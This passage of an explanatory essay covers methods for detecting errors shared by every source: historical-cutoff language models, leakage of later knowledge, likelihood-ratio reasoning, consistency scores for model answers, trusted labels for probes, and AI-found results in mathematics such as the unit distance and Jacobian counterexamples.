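Poor transcription is one cause of this weakness. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on old pages transcribed by conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning of the software's output raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text, which would spoil the experiment.

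### Keeping later knowledge out

Even leakage rates as low as those in the table could undermine a test of a shared error, because the test may depend on a single fact that one modern footnote could supply. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to remove documents containing anachronisms, yet talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. Luo and colleagues tested for leaks with historical events, but those tests would not show whether a corrected scientific value had leaked in. They acknowledge that modern social values could also leak in and would be hard to detect.

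Teaching the model to hold a conversation can also leak modern knowledge into it. A current Claude model scored talkie's answers during this stage, and another took part in practice conversations with it. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback shaped talkie's behaviour in ways that do not fit its period. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. They took its example answers from old texts and allowed only words from the source passage, plus common function words such as "the". The versions without conversational training would be safer for studying what a model encodes.

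Those versions are poor at answering questions directly. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the years from 1831 to 1930, talkie did best when the researchers compared the probabilities models gave to possible answers, but far worse than current models when it had to write the answers itself. The benchmark rewards answers that fit the period, so a high score does not mean a model can recognise the period's errors.

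Probabilities have a weakness too, because they also reflect style. Models trained mostly on recent text did worse than random guessing on some of the benchmark's questions because they assigned higher probabilities to modern wording than to authentic wording. Luo and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in 1800s prose. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while the modern Qwen3 4B's fell from 66% to 54%. A fair test would therefore have to state the accepted claim and the correct one in the same style, preferably that of the period.

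### Which errors could such a model test?

The four historical cases would need different models. Talkie's text covers most of the period in which physicists accepted Millikan's charge, but it may also include the first X-ray results that conflicted with it. Talkie's text covers only the early years of the agreement on 48 chromosomes. Luo and colleagues mention Ranke-4B, a family of smaller models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. The model with the latest cutoff would include more of the agreement on 48 chromosomes and still exclude the correction.

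TypewriterLM's text could include Kelvin's calculations, the geologists' objections and the first radioactive dates. That would test whether a model can tell which of several conflicting sources is right, an easier task than finding an error that nearly all sources share.

The hormone case may be the most practical to test. Luo and colleagues also describe families of models that other researchers built mainly to study financial forecasting, with a separate training cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. The 2001 model's training text could include the observational studies and the 1998 trial but not the results of the Women's Health Initiative. Researchers could check whether a probe or a coherence method applied to this model casts doubt on the claim that hormones protect the heart, then repeat the test on the 2003 model, whose training text could include those results. The largest of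 these models has only 4 billion parameters, so researchers would first need to check that it had learned the medical consensus.

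## What kinds of evidence can reveal an error that every source shares?

Each overturned consensus gave way to evidence that would have come out differently if the consensus had been right. This is the general condition for detecting a shared error: the truth and the error must differ in some effect that someone can observe. Once the sources agree on a claim, a further observation helps only if its likelihood ratio differs from 1:

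likelihood ratio = P(observation | claim true, sources agree) / P(observation | claim false, sources agree)

The table applies this to the belief in 1955 that human cells have 48 chromosomes. The probabilities are invented.

| Further observation | Probability if 48 is right | Probability if 48 is a shared error | Likelihood ratio for 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another textbook gives 48 | 99% | 99% | 1 |
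| A model trained on the textbooks answers 48 | 99% | 99% | 1 |
| A much clearer slide shows 46 | 5% | 90% | 1 to 18 |

A thousand more textbooks would leave the odds where they were, while one clear slide would cut them by a factor of 18.

### Collisions with other beliefs

A false claim has consequences, and some of them may contradict things that a model has learned elsewhere. Suppose a model is 99% sure of a claim and 90% sure of each of k other facts, any one of which would rule the claim out. The claim can be true only if all k facts are false. If the facts would be wrong independently of each other:

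P(claim is true) = 0.99 × 0.1ᵏ / (0.99 × 0.1ᵏ + 0.01)

One such conflict lowers the probability of the claim from 99% to 91%, two lower it to 50%, and three lower it to 9%. But if all three facts came from the same handbook and would be wrong together, the three conflicts would lower it only to 91%.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence*, measured how well a model's answers hold together around a fact. They collected 2,000 facts and about eight related questions for each, on matters such as what the fact presupposes or implies. If p is the share of right answers to the main question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the related ones, then:

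score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

A model that always gets the main question right, and gets four related questions right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, scores 0.77.

The main test used only facts that a model had answered correctly in all 30 samples, so repeated sampling gave no reason for doubt. Misleading remarks from other AI agents were then added to the prompt. Some agents gave a wrong answer, and others only talked about the person or thing it named. The table compares the facts with the lowest and highest scores.

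| Model | Accuracy after misleading remarks, lowest-scoring 35% of facts | Accuracy after misleading remarks, highest-scoring 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 77.3% | 88.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.4% | 81.3% |

The related questions therefore reveal a weakness that repeated sampling misses. However, the score measures how firmly a model holds a correct answer, not whether an answer is correct. Calculating it requires an answer key, and the test left out every fact the model got wrong.

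Someone could adapt the score to count the model's most common answers instead of the correct ones. A falsehood that the model had learned well would then score highly if people had worked out the related answers from it, as biologists worked out 24 pairs of human chromosomes from the mistaken total of 48.

When every source makes the same false claim, only facts that people established without relying on that claim can expose the error. Facts from distant subjects are more likely to meet this condition but less likely to be relevant to the claim.

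A firmly held belief is also harder to correct. Xu and colleagues trained a model to give the same answers about 100 newly learned facts whatever else was in the prompt. Its accuracy under misleading prompts was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best alternative training method. They warn that the same technique could protect false information against correction.

### A source with different causes of error

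Suppose that several sources all rely on the same evidence, which is misleading in 5% of cases. As with jurors who see the same evidence, their agreement can then favour a claim by at most 19 to 1. Someone now runs a separate test that is right 95% of the time, and the result is no. A true claim would produce that result 5% of the time and a false one 95% of the time, so the combined ratio is:

19 × (0.05 / 0.95) = 1

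The single test cancels the evidence from the whole group, whether the group has 20 members or 20 million, so a claim that started at even odds returns to even odds. A second independent test with the same result would lower the claim's probability to 5%.

People usually trust a new method less than this. If there is a 20% chance that the test doesn't work and answers yes or no at random, the claim still has a probability of about 76% after a negative result. Physicists had a similar reason for doubt when the first X-ray results conflicted with Millikan's value for the electron's charge, because the theory behind the new measurement might have been wrong.

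The test must also be independent of whatever misled the group. Some kinds of dependence do much more harm to agreement than to disagreement. Suppose the tester sometimes skips the test and reports the accepted answer, which is yes:

| How often the tester copies the accepted answer | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Likelihood ratio of a no |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 19 to 1 | 1 to 19 |
| Half the time | 1.9 to 1 | 1 to 19 |
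| 90% of the time | 1.1 to 1 | 1 to 19 |

A result that contradicts the claim can come only from a real test, so copying doesn't weaken it as evidence, but does make it rare. A tester who copies 90% of the time would contradict a false claim in only 9.5% of cases, and might then decide not to publish, as the Swedish group did with its counts of 46 chromosomes.

To judge whether two sources are independent, it helps to list what both rely on, including data, instruments, assumed values and theories, and to work out which errors in these would lead both to the same false answer. The X-ray measurement was independent of Millikan's in the way that mattered because it did not use his figure for the viscosity of air. Kelvin's calculations for the Earth and the Sun used different formulas, but both assumed that he had included every important process. Having different developers is weak evidence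 that language models are independent, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often made the same mistakes.

Knowing the expected answer also links sources, but people can remove this link. The biologists who counted chromosomes could have mixed human slides with slides from other species and asked someone who didn't know which was which to count them all.

The sources' past record also helps, because two methods that have often been wrong about the same questions probably share a cause of error. But this check needs questions whose answers are now known, so it can miss a flaw that affects only unsettled ones. None of these steps proves that the sources are independent, because they can only rule out links that someone has thought of.

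### What a few trusted labels can do

A trusted label is an answer to one question that someone has established without relying on the consensus. A few such labels can be enough to decide between the options left by a method that has already narrowed the choice. Contrast-consistent search sorts statements into two groups, and one label is enough to show which group is true. If a search found eight candidate features in a model's activations, three labels could single one out, provided each label eliminated half of the remaining candidates.

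A label can rule out a candidate feature only if the candidates give different answers, so questions that everyone gets right cannot separate a feature for truth from one for expert opinion. If experts share an error on 5 of every 1,000 questions, a random sample of 100 has only a 39% chance of including at least one of those errors. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 600 questions.

It would be much more efficient to check only the questions on which the candidate features disagree, which in this example means five questions instead of 1,000. If a check is right 95% of the time, checking one disputed question would favour the correct feature by 19 to 1. Two checks that agreed would favour it by 361 to 1 if their errors were independent.

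People could then apply that feature to questions that nobody can check. This is the most attractive use of labels, because correcting one error could help correct others, but it also has the weakest support. It works only if the model encodes truth separately from opinion, and a feature that tracks truth in biology may not track it in history. Adding easy labels to unsupervised probes helped only sometimes, even when the competing feature was a cruder one, such as toxicity. The adversarial probes that caught planted falsehoods needed labels for many other planted claims.

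### Experiments and forecasts

An experiment can supply information that no existing text contains, as the randomised trial of hormones did. Checking forecasts against outcomes can sometimes do the same with less effort. Text written before an event cannot contain its outcome, so the outcome can be evidence against an expectation that every forecaster shares.

One surprise is weak evidence of a shared error, because events with a probability of 90% fail to happen one time in ten. But if forecasters give a probability of 90% to each of 100 unrelated events and only 60 happen, the forecasters clearly shared some error. If the forecasts had been accurate, about 90 would have happened, with a standard deviation of 3. The events have to be unrelated because a hundred forecasts about companies that would all suffer in a recession amount to little more than one test.

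Forecasts can test a claim only if the claim affects what people will later observe. The number of human chromosomes, for example, would make no difference to most events that people forecast.

### Mathematical expectations that AI overturned

A mathematical proof can also settle a question regardless of which answer the sources support. In 2026, AI models found several results that contradicted common expectations. The clearest case involves a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

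The best known arrangements were square grids, which give about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. According to OpenAI (2026), mathematicians widely believed the conjecture that no arrangement could do much better. They had also proved that the conjecture holds, in a sense, for most other ways of measuring distance. A method that scored claims by how well they agreed with related results and prevailing beliefs would have scored the conjecture highly.

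One of OpenAI's internal models disproved the unit distance conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements of n points have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs exactly one unit apart, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom et al., 2026) checks the argument and gives a simpler version.

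A mathematical derivation could expose the error, but counting pairs in real arrangements could hardly have done so, because the guaranteed count overtakes the grid's only when log log n exceeds C/0.014. If C were 0.5, n would need more than a quadrillion digits.

OpenAI has not published the model's corpus, but it almost certainly included papers that treated the grid as close to the best possible. It could not have included a disproof, because none existed yet. It probably did include the ideas the disproof uses, which were well known in algebraic number theory, a distant field that few people had expected to help. A majority vote among the model's samples on whether the conjecture was true would probably have matched the prevailing belief. The model instead derived a disproof, which mathematicians accepted because they could check each step.

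A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, later arrived at the same central approach without internet access, working within *Stellar Colosseum*, a system that runs many AI agents on one problem (*Stellar Colosseum*, 2026). This makes it more plausible that the ingredients of the approach were in ordinary training text. It adds little evidence that the theorem is true, because two models trained on similar text could share a mistaken argument.

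### An exponent of 9/4

The second reversal concerns the number of arithmetic steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers, called matrices. The textbook method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81, and by 2026 other researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries.

Many researchers expected the limit to be exactly 2. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," the computer scientist Chris Umans said in Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), though he admitted it was hard to tell scientific thinking from wishful thinking. But when a colleague asked Strassen whether 2 was possible, he said no five times.

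Decades of falling records could not show whether the exponent's limit was 2 or 2.25, because any record above 2.25 fits both. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by a model, that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, which is also compatible with a limit of 2.

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, proved the same upper bound with an explicit algorithm. The method obtains c + 2 products of polynomials from only c multiplications, at the cost of making the polynomials slightly longer. Repeating it in a suitable way achieves any exponent above:

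(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

This value is 2.367 when c = 10, already slightly below the earlier record, and 2.261 when c = 100. For very large c, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the value approaches (3/2) × (3/2) = 9/4. Pass built on one of OpenAI's constructions, so the two proofs are not fully independent. This dependence matters less than it would between two witnesses, because Pass proves every step again.

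Only a lower bound could rule out an exponent of 2, and OpenAI released one on November 24. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the proof works by contradiction. It shows that a faster algorithm would make it possible to repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether the entries in a list are all different, until the networks were smaller than a separate theorem allows.

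The result also applies to matrices of any given size. For example, multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices takes at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, five times the number of entries in the answer. Maier reports that OpenAI also formalised the value of the exponent in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. According to that proof, the exponent is exactly 9/4, not 2 as had been hoped.

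### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. If a certain quantity, the Jacobian determinant, is never zero, the map can be reversed near every point. The conjecture was that such a map can also be reversed as a whole. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It turns (x, y, z) into three numbers:

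first = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

second = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the result doesn't determine the starting point. For the second point, xy is −3/2, and the first coordinate of the result is (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. A reader can check the other two coordinates in the same way.

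Finding the example was much harder than checking it. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post by the mathematician Terence Tao on the blog What's new, counts about 1,300 terms that had to cancel in the determinant, while a general map of this degree has only 120 adjustable numbers in each of its three formulas. He thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed.

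This case was less clearly a shared error than the belief about unit distances. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blogger describes asking Claude what mathematicians had believed, a few days after the announcement. Claude replied that they had been divided and that the conjecture was still open. The reply shows that retrieving an answer is different from deriving one, since a model can hold an outdated account of a problem that a model of the same family has helped to solve.

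The counterexample also exposed a related error. Mathematicians had already proved that the Gaussian Moments Conjecture implies the Jacobian conjecture. The two conjectures were consistent with each other, and the implication alone could not show that either was false. Once the Jacobian conjecture was disproved, however, it followed that the Gaussian Moments Conjecture was false too. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes how a ChatGPT model, told that the Jacobian conjecture had been disproved, constructed a counterexample to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture with four variables. Claude Fable 5 then found one with three.

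### What formal checking covers

Computers can check such results regardless of what mathematicians expect. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified Alpöge's map in the proof-checking system Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Others verified it the same day in Lean, a separate system. A bug in one system would be unlikely to produce the same mistake in the other.

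Formal checks can share assumptions. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean proof of the unit distance result that takes two older theorems as given. A separate proof of about 33,000 lines relies on the same two. If either theorem were false, both proofs would still pass, so comparing them would not reveal the error. There is no particular reason to doubt the theorems.

People also have to check that the formal statement is the one they care about. The Lean version of the 9/4 theorem covers algorithms that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper's theorem also allows division. Maier notes that an older result by Strassen largely closes this gap, because it shows that division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems.

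Errors in unchecked proofs can spread like other errors. In October, OpenAI withdrew three unformalised manuscripts in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error.

Deriving the truth is not yet a reliable way to find shared errors. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release contained results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given its model. A failed attempt to refute a belief is therefore weak evidence for it.

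However, these results could provide the trusted labels that probes need. Researchers could take a model trained before May 2026 and test whether any feature in its activations marks the unit distance conjecture as false. A feature that tracks expert opinion should mark it as true. A few problems would not show that a feature tracks truth in general, and the model might encode nothing about the answer until it had worked through a proof.

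Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because the correct answer follows from premises that everyone already accepts. John Perry's criticism of Kelvin was partly of this kind, since it required no new discovery. But reasoning from accepted premises could not have shown that humans have 46 chromosomes, which someone had to find by looking at better cells. A proof assistant would also have missed Millikan's error, because the charge he reported did follow from his measurements and the wrong value for the viscosity of air.
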